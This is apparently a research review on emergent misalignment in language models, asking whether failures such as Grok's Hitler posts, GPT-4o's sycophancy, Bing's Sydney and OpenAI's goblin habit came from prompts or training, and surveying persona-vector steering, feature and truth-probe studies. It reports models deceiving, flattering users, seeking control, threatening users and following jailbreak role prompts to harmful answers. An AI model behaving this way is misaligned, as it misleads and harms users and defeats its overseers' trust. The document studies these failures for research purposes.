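They suggest that a small add-on cannot hold a separate insecure-coding skill, so training strengthens a bad character that the model can already play. With more room, training can build the skill without strengthening the character. The inference account does not obviously explain this pattern, since the examples are equally good evidence of malice whichever weights training adjusts. But the pattern has limits. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the harm is plain in the text, still made about 22% of answers misaligned. Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion weights trained on insecure code showed little misalignment at any rank.

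Nadaf, by contrast, found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one made a 14-billion-weight model more broadly misaligned. If breadth is mere spillover, dividing the data should dilute it. But if the model is drawing conclusions about an author, bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount on one. The result therefore favours inference, though it comes from only one model. The two accounts can also both be true, because "this author is malicious" may be the easiest solution for the optimiser to find.

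Researchers have explained what changes in the model as either amplification or erosion. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed amplification in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found internal features of "misaligned personas", one of which, a toxic persona, most strongly controls the effect. Giordani proposed erosion. A base model, trained only on raw text, has no particular manners, and later training adds them. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code erodes them. Giordani measured the probability each model gave to the reply about killing dangerous humans. The misaligned model's figures closely resembled the base model's, while the ordinary assistant model's were far lower.

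That resemblance is evidence for erosion, but erosion alone can't explain the misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt compared the activations of several fine-tuned versions of one assistant model. All of them had drifted back toward the base model by nearly the same amount, including those trained on secure code and those that behaved well. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code had also shifted in a direction associated with misaligned answers. This second finding is slightly weaker than it seems, because the researchers derived that direction partly from the same LoRA models.

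A simpler objection to erosion is that misalignment appears even in models that had little or no alignment to lose. Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned the base model itself on insecure code with LoRA, and 1.8% of its answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues likewise report the effect in models without safety training. Erosion may still contribute in models that have some alignment to lose. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that bad fine-tuning of four open models both strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and for the assistant's identity.

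In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to any explanation in which an evil persona takes over. Before training the model on harmful data, they used its activations to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training requests. After training, closer questions tended to draw nastier answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and nastiness. If the model had simply become an evil character, it should have been about as evil on distant subjects. Changing only the format of the training data, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

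These results rule out a clean switch from one character to another. They are weaker evidence against the inference account, which could allow a model to conclude that its author is malicious mainly in situations like those it trained on.

### Different data, different characters

Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans, in eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. They also summarise earlier work by Wang and colleagues with a similar result. In that work, training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

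The models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six datasets and asked each version which of two descriptions it resembled, one of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned one.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
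|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% of trials | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | never | 65% |
| Bad security advice | never | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | never | 92% |

The model trained on security advice was among the most harmful, but it identified itself as aligned every time. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own replies beside a substitute, it picked out its own reply 97% of the time if the reply was harmless and only 14% of the time if it was harmful. The financial model picked out 99% of its harmful replies but failed to pick out many of its harmless ones. An early test on a Llama model found a similar split.

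Marks and colleagues' picture of a single malicious character explains the financial model better than the security model. One can revise it to account for this difference by supposing that some data teaches "I am a villain" and other data teaches "I am a respectable professional who happens to give terrible advice". But nobody has shown why legal advice should teach the villain persona and medical advice the professional one.

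Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that the fine-tuned models they tested have a coherent character. They asked each model "Who are you?" a hundred times. Most gave a jumble of answers and often failed to name the company that had made them. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code mostly identified itself correctly, but its answers became jumbled too when the researchers told it to reply as a Python string. They conclude that the training destabilised a good character rather than giving the models a bad one.

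Weckauff and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency, in which a model often gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same question. Every model gave a harmful answer to a larger share of the questions when it had ten tries at each than when it had one. Grok's contradictory posts about Hitler are therefore weak evidence of whether its prompt or its training was at fault.

### A system prompt that worked through training

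Tagade and colleagues also ran an experiment that makes the distinction between prompts and training less clear. Qwen2.5-32B has a default system prompt, beginning "You are Qwen", which the software inserts into any training example that lacks a system prompt. The usual datasets for emergent misalignment contain no system prompts, so researchers who used this model had been training it with a prompt that told it that it was Qwen, perhaps without thinking much about it.

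The team repeated the fine-tuning on three datasets, removing the identity prompt and changing nothing else. Misalignment fell on all three, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

In the notation used earlier, the fine-tuned weights $\theta'$ depend on the system prompt present during training. Writing that dependence out gives

$$y \sim p_{\theta'(s_{\text{train}})}(y \mid s_{\text{test}}, c, x)$$

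so a prompt can affect a reply in two places. The operator can delete $s_{\text{test}}$ this afternoon. The influence of $s_{\text{train}}$ is in the weights, and it stays there when the text is gone. The educational control works through the same channel, with the user's message in place of the system prompt, and developers exploit it deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting.

It is less clear why the identity prompt makes things worse. Tagade and colleagues argue that bad training needs a well-defined character to act on, and that the prompt supplies one. There may be a simpler explanation. If the test conversations included the identity prompt, they were more like the training data of a model trained with that prompt than of a model trained without it, and bad habits may carry over less well to conversations unlike the training data.

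Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that such habits can depend on a prompt. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, after which it looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. Misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total, when a system prompt about coding resembled the context of its original bad training. Separating the two explanations of the Qwen result would require testing each model with and without the identity prompt.

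### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

The laboratory models learned from deliberately written bad examples. Companies don't usually train their products that way, but they do use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores are slightly wrong, the persona can change even when the data contains no bad examples.

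This happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

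OpenAI published a second, much franker post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

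A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be $R = r_{\text{primary}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$. A candid answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 6 and 8. With $w = 0.2$, the candid answer has the higher total reward, 8.0 to 7.6. Raising $w$ to 0.5 gives the flattering answer the higher total, 10.0 to 9.5, even though neither signal has changed and the primary one still scores the candid answer higher. Training then pushes the model toward flattery on every question with scores like these.

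OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures for such tests, so the test partly repeated the error in the reward, because a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

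By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. As with Grok's surname, changing the prompt helped with a fault that the prompt had not caused.

The restoration of the old model is better evidence for a failure in the weights than xAI offered for a failure in its prompt, because OpenAI named the changes in training and explained how they could produce the flattery. But neither company published before-and-after rates. OpenAI also noted that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, which would be an effect of context.

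GPT-4o's flattery was much less surprising than emergent misalignment. People like agreement, so training the model with a new reward that measured what people liked made it agreeable. It went beyond compliments to endorsing users' anger and rash decisions, but these are all ways of telling users what they want to hear.

### The goblins

A sillier case reveals more about how prompts and training interact. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to check for them. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase caused little alarm, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

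At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. One, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. An investigator with only these figures would have blamed the Nerdy prompt, which was partly responsible.

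OpenAI also examined the training reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion.

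That detail bears on a question that Bigelow and colleagues' formula left open, whether training works by raising the model's starting inclination toward a persona. If it does, a rare behaviour should become more common by about the same factor whatever the prompt. Mentions of goblins roughly fit this pattern, but they are only one verbal habit in one company's models. OpenAI suspects that the habit also grew stronger because some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, went back into later training data.

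OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. OpenAI then added an instruction not to mention the creatures to Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

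Deleting the Nerdy prompt removed much of the habit from one model, but the next model had the habit without any such prompt. Like Qwen's identity prompt, the Nerdy prompt had a lasting effect because it was used in training, as $s_{\text{train}}$.

### Sydney

The best-known persona failure before Grok's, that of Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, is also the hardest to classify. Microsoft released the chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and became possessive or threatening. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife.

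Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, which is close to what xAI said about Grok two years later. After Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, the outbursts became much rarer. This is consistent with a fault in the context, but also with a badly trained character that emerged only in long conversations.

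The system prompt may also have contributed. Users got the bot to reveal a long list of instructions that included the name Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed that the list was genuine. The company later disclosed that the model was an early version of GPT-4, but it never published a full account of how that version was trained to act as an assistant, or any test of the same weights under a different prompt.

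## What prompts, training and steering have in common inside the model

There is good evidence that prompts, fine-tuning and steering all push a model's activations in the same few directions, though it is better for some kinds of persona than others. This is a stronger claim than that all three take effect through activations, which is true of everything a model computes. Researchers can find a direction by changing only the system prompt, and the same direction then tracks how fine-tuning changes the model's character.

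### How to build a persona direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and Lambert goes through it step by step. The researcher starts with a trait, such as "evil", and a short description of it. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and one suppressing it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. For each answer the researcher records the activations at one chosen layer and averages them over the answer's tokens, which gives a single list of numbers $a_i$. The persona direction is the difference between the two groups' averages:

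$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait and $S^-$ the set that don't.

A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it contains only three and the researcher asks two questions. The average activations for the two answers are (3, 1, 5) and (5, 1, 3) under the evil prompt, and (0, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 3) under the kind prompt. The group means are (4, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), and subtracting the second from the first gives $v$ = (3, −2, 0). The third number is zero because it changes with the question but not with the prompt.

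Suppose the model now answers a new question under an ordinary prompt, and its activation at some token is (1, 2, 6). Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds half of $v$, which gives (2.5, 1, 6). Steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ subtracts half of $v$, which gives (−0.5, 3, 6), further from evil than the original activation.

With $\alpha = 1$, steering adds exactly the average difference that the evil prompt made compared with the kind one. This kind of laboratory steering vector reproduces a prompt's average effect without the prompt, so it is not very surprising that steering and prompting produce similar behaviour. The reproduction is crude because steering adds the same amount at every token, while Heyman and Vandeputte found that the effect of real prompts varies from token to token.

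Steering vectors have remarkably predictable effects. Lambert describes a model steered toward evil at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.5 its advice is slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enjoyment. Lambert also reports that Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with steering strength. Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" raised the scores for both openness and extraversion, although extraversion rose much more.

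Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved models along these vectors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarise the result as a strong correlation between this shift and how much of the trait the models then showed. Marks and colleagues point out that examples placed in the context also move activations along these vectors.

### Directions older than the assistant

If prompts and training use the same directions, those directions probably existed before either. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Early snapshots can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

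Researchers extracted working persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict raw text. Vectors from these early snapshots also steered the fully trained assistant. This is slightly surprising because the earliest vectors pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0). But that is still well above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score very close to zero.

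The evil vector reached full strength early in pretraining, while the humour vector had barely formed by the end. Of the later training stages, training on preferences between answers most weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training strengthens or weakens a persona but doesn't create it. Their evidence covers four traits in one 7-billion-weight model, with a similar result in an 8-billion-weight model.

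### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to whole characters. They used 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't play the part, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

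The models also answered the questions as themselves, with a neutral system prompt or none at all. The axis is the average activation for these default answers minus the average of the role vectors:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The ordinary assistant persona sits near one end of the axis, close to consultants and reviewers, and bards and ghosts sit toward the other. The researchers also searched for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without specifying which persona was the default. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

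Unlike the vector for evil, this axis has one end that comes from training, since a finished model acts as the Assistant without being prompted to. The comparison therefore puts a trained persona and 275 prompted ones on the same scale.

Steering along the axis controls how readily a model departs from its trained identity. When researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose when steered hard enough.

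A second experiment used prompts that tell a model to play someone who would go along with a harmful request. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request on its own. Steering toward the Assistant end cut the rate significantly, usually because the model redirected the answer to something harmless rather than refusing. Changing the activations partly cancelled the prompt's effect, which meets the mechanism test for an instruction-induced failure.

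Models also drift along the axis without a role prompt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about the model's nature drew them away. That sounds a lot like Sydney, Bing's chatbot. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and very little on its position the turn before. If Sydney worked the same way, the length of a conversation mattered less than what users had just said.

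A model's distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how harmful its later answers were. The prompts for an angel and a demon moved Qwen about equally far along the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis can therefore be used to detect that a persona has slipped, but not to identify what has replaced it.

Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line captures everything about the Assistant, and think parts of the persona may be in the weights without showing up in the activations. The models they tested were much less capable than frontier models.

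### Blocking a prompted direction during training

A correlation between a persona vector and a trained-in trait could be a by-product of some deeper change. Nadaf tested this by removing the vector during training.

Nadaf first developed a cleaner way to find the vector. The usual method compares evil and kind answers that contain different words, so the vector mixes up the character with what the character happens to say. Nadaf instead had the model write each answer once, under a neutral prompt, and then ran that same text through it twice, with one system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

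Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which together form a subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random ones. Most of what they had in common was distinct from writing style, since the shared persona subspace overlapped by only 0.182 with one built in the same way from changes of style.

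To project a direction out of an activation is to subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h \rightarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

In the three-number example, projecting (3, −2, 0) out of the steered activation (2.5, 1, 6) leaves about (1.23, 1.85, 6). The model can no longer use that direction for anything, including helpful behavior. Nadaf projected out the whole subspace at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice, and also ran the reverse experiment by adding the subspace to the unmodified model.

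| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | Same operation with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, with no other change | 27.7% | – |
| Projected the subspace out throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added the subspace to the original model, at five rising doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment at any dose |
| Projected the subspace out only after fine-tuning | About a third fewer | No reduction |

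This is probably the best single piece of evidence that prompts and training change the same thing inside the model. The subspace came entirely from system prompts. Training on bad advice produced no broad misalignment when the subspace was removed, and steering strongly enough with it caused misalignment without any bad training. At the highest steering strength, the model gave more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned one, and at least 98% of its answers were still coherent.

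Misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf took the direction for the ordinary Assistant out of the subspace and repeated the experiment. This addresses the worry that the subspace overlaps considerably with the Assistant direction, so that removing the subspace might just damage the model's normal manner.

The other worry, which is harder to answer, is that the projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice on the subject it had trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may already be part of the bad persona. Or the projection may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, in which case the experiment shows less about how misalignment spreads. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection got full marks for learning it, but that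 score comes from the same scale of good and bad behaviour, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The random control is also imperfect, because Nadaf matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity ran through them, and removing directions that carry more activity may have a larger effect. All the numbers come from one 14-billion-weight model fine-tuned with small add-on modules. Drake and Eberstadt offer some support from other models. They tried the same kind of projection on two other sizes of Qwen model, with a different fine-tuning method, and misalignment fell in both.

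The last row of the table complicates the case that prompts, training and steering work the same way inside the model. Once the bad training was complete, removing the subspace eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%. Nadaf's experiment can't show whether the trained model had acquired other ways of producing bad behaviour or the projection works less well at that stage.

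The common ground doesn't extend to the weights either. In a slightly different training set-up, Nadaf stopped the weight updates from moving along the subspace, and misalignment barely changed (26.6% against 26.7%). In models that were already misaligned, about 0.3% of the weight change lay along the subspace, and subtracting that part didn't help. A prompt and a bad dataset can thus have a similar effect on the activations even though the weight changes from training look nothing like a persona vector.

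Training models on different kinds of bad data changes their internals in similar ways. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in much the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five heads that contributed most to misalignment in each model were in the same locations in every fine-tuned version, and their activations were partly interchangeable between models.

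### Features found without contrasting prompts

Using a prompted direction to show that prompts and training are alike is somewhat circular, because a researcher who looks for misalignment with a tool made from prompts will tend to find the part that resembles prompting. A sparse autoencoder avoids this because researchers don't specify which traits it should find. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer with it, and they work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

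Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o while it processed text from its pretraining data. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature had become more active in every misaligned model they examined.

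In ordinary text, the feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to take on a persona. The researchers found the feature by studying the effects of training, then found that it also responds to prompts. Nadaf worked in the opposite direction, and the two results support each other.

But no single feature produced the same mixture of misbehaviour as any of the bad datasets. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often without making more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce those errors.

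Vetter and colleagues repeated the exercise on four open models. They chose about 30 promising features for each, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when turned up. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time in any of the four models. Fifty random features per model, drawn from those that fine-tuning had strengthened most, had almost no effect. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers in some misaligned models to about 1%.

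Two of their results are reasons to be careful about inferring causes from features. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best produced misalignment did not reliably remove it from models trained on different subjects.

### Evidence about who is speaking

Why should a prompt and a dataset converge on the same directions? Marks and colleagues' answer is that a prompt, like the training examples in the inference account of emergent misalignment, gives the model evidence about the character it is writing. If $z$ stands for the character, the odds between a bad one and a good one would be a sum on a logarithmic scale:

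$$\log \frac{P(z_{\text{bad}})}{P(z_{\text{good}})} = \text{pretraining} + \text{evidence from fine-tuning} + \text{evidence from prompt and context}$$

On this view, fine-tuning is a kind of conditioning, which in probability theory means revising probabilities in light of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues interpret their formula similarly, treating examples in the context as evidence and steering as a change to the model's prior belief, which applies regardless of the input.

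The most direct support is an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues. The model was trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. It had learned the behavior from training on the kind of statement that normally goes in a system prompt.

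Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning is only conditioning, somewhat too strong for the evidence. For example, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new skill, which conditioning could not give them because it only brings out skill a model already has. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more training after pretraining could make models less like their pretrained versions, and so harder to explain in terms of inherited characters.

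One of their own experiments fits poorly with a simple picture of training as a choice of character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and had the model continue the user's words. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Across many variants of the test, the pretrained version wrote the two results about equally often, so training had evidently affected text outside the assistant's part.

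They also raise the problem of the streetlight effect, which applies to nearly everything in the sections above. Features that a model inherits from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates from scratch. If so, researchers will keep finding that training reuses old personas, partly because those are what their tools can detect.

### Misalignment from examples in the context

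If the argument about evidence is right, bad examples in the prompt should be able to cause emergent misalignment without any training, and in some models they do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other things.

Gemini gave broadly misaligned replies about 30% of the time when the advice appeared as earlier questions with an assistant's answers, but less than 1% of the time when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. The gap was just as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, so Gemini wasn't simply repeating the advice.

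Further tests showed that the effect depended on whether the prompt presented the bad advice as behaviour to continue, not on the layout of the examples. Questions and answers labelled as negative examples had no effect. An explicit request to keep up the same style and attitude raised the rate from zero to 68% for documents, and from 4% to 52% for a log of assistant replies. The request was not enough without harmful content.

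Those are much the same elements as in xAI's account of July 2025, which included hateful threads and an instruction to reflect their tone. Liu and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1, a later model than those involved in July. Examples of bad financial advice made it misaligned about 11 percentage points more often than the same advice in documents did. It largely resisted requests to continue harmful text that a tool had returned.

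Several other frontier and open models showed no gap between examples and documents. Whether a model draws the inference about character, or at least acts on it, therefore depends on its weights. Liu and colleagues measured only replies, so their experiment passes a version of the output test but can't show that bad examples in Gemini's context work through the same directions as bad training would.

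### What steering can show about a deployed failure

Suppose engineers add a persona vector to their model's activations and get the same vile replies that users have been complaining about. This shows that the model can already produce those replies when its activations shift in that way. It didn't need new knowledge or skills to misbehave, so a modest change to its prompt or training could have been enough.

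The engineers still don't know whether the real failure happened this way. A model may have several ways to produce hateful text, and Vetter and colleagues' results show that a feature can be very good at causing misalignment even if a particular round of training didn't rely on it. To find out, the engineers would need activations from the conversations that went wrong. If those had shifted along the vector, and if cancelling the shift stopped the bad replies, the vector was part of the failure. It also matters how much of the failure stops. In Nadaf's fine-tuned model, cancelling the shift would have left most of the misalignment in place.

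Even a complete success would not show whether the prompt or the training was to blame. In the worked example, the activation (2.5, 1, 6) came from steering, but a system prompt, a hostile thread or a bad dataset could have produced the same three numbers. The more closely these causes converge on one direction, the less a reading along that direction helps identify the cause. Other measurements may distinguish them better. Truth probes, which measure whether a model represents a statement as true, have found differences between prompted and trained personas.

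xAI said nothing about activations when it explained Grok's failure. Steering results from Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o make it plausible that eleven dull lines of instructions and a hostile thread could have brought out a character that Grok had learned from its training data. They are equally compatible with Mowshowitz's early guess that bad fine-tuning had brought it out. To choose between the two, someone would still have to vary the prompt and the weights separately.

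## How prompted and trained personas differ

Two models can shift along the same persona direction, give the same vile answers and still differ in what they represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that a model prompted to play a character mostly kept representing the character's false beliefs as false. In models with emergent misalignment, the representations of some false statements had moved noticeably towards true. This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of failure differ inside the model, although the difference doesn't depend strictly on whether the change came from a prompt or from the weights.

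### What the model represents as true

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers ran 800 true and 800 false statements through a model, recorded the activations $h$ at one layer, and fitted a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

that is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They then rescaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The "lift" of a false statement is how far its score rises after training.

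They built 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and another 120 on similar topics that the person would have known were false.

The lightest ways of creating a persona were a system prompt and up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context. The team also fine-tuned models on 300 replies in character. The most thorough method, character training, starts from a short constitution that describes the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes replies that follow it, and the model being trained learns to prefer those replies to its own. In the last round, it is trained on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, the team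 produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth, objected that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model stood by the claim. A separate question tested whether it would reason from the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Truth-probe lift | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
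|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model fine-tuned to be Darwin would assert that the aether carries light but usually would not defend the claim when challenged. It often retracted the claim while still speaking as Darwin, so its failure to defend the claim doesn't mean that the persona had broken down.

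Prompting isn't in the table because the researchers scored it differently. A prompt leaves the weights alone, so they used the original model's probe and reported a "protection gap", where $\Delta$ is the change in a group's average score:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed in the era}} - \Delta_{\text{false even then}}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a prompt lowers the first group's score by 1.0 and the second's by 1.9. The gap is +0.9, even though both groups look more false than before. The measured gap was +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for persona fine-tuning. A prompt therefore singles out the character's beliefs about as well as fine-tuning does, but it leaves them close to the other falsehoods.

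These gaps are in raw units and can't be compared with the lifts in the table. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the team measured all the methods in rescaled units. The gap for prompting was only +0.03, and it appeared in only 9 of the 15 personas. Yet the prompts worked very well at getting the model to adopt a persona. Llama answered as the character every time the researchers asked about its identity.

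### New weights, same beliefs

Persona fine-tuning changes the weights, but on these measures it looks much more like prompting than like emergent misalignment. Measuring depth therefore may not distinguish a trained fault from a prompted one, since we would expect a shallow result both from a bad prompt and from fine-tuning that taught the model to play a part.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 replies in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, matching the number of examples and the training settings used for the medical model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, while the medical model defended 45.8%. How often a model displays its persona doesn't explain the difference either. The model with emergent misalignment showed a larger internal change than the prompted model, even though it gave misaligned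 answers only 6% of the time and the prompted model was always in character.

One hypothesis is that persona fine-tuning steers the model toward a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's picture of the world. The results of training on medical advice fit this fairly well. Of 13 categories of false statement, the largest increases were for denial of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise of the people responsible for them (+0.27), while the score for ordinary facts barely changed (+0.01).

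In July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler, which falls into the category with the second-largest lift. That doesn't show that the fault was in Grok's weights, because the categories describe statements, and a prompted model can write the same statements without any shift in its truth representation. Only someone with access to Grok's activations could check whether that representation had shifted.

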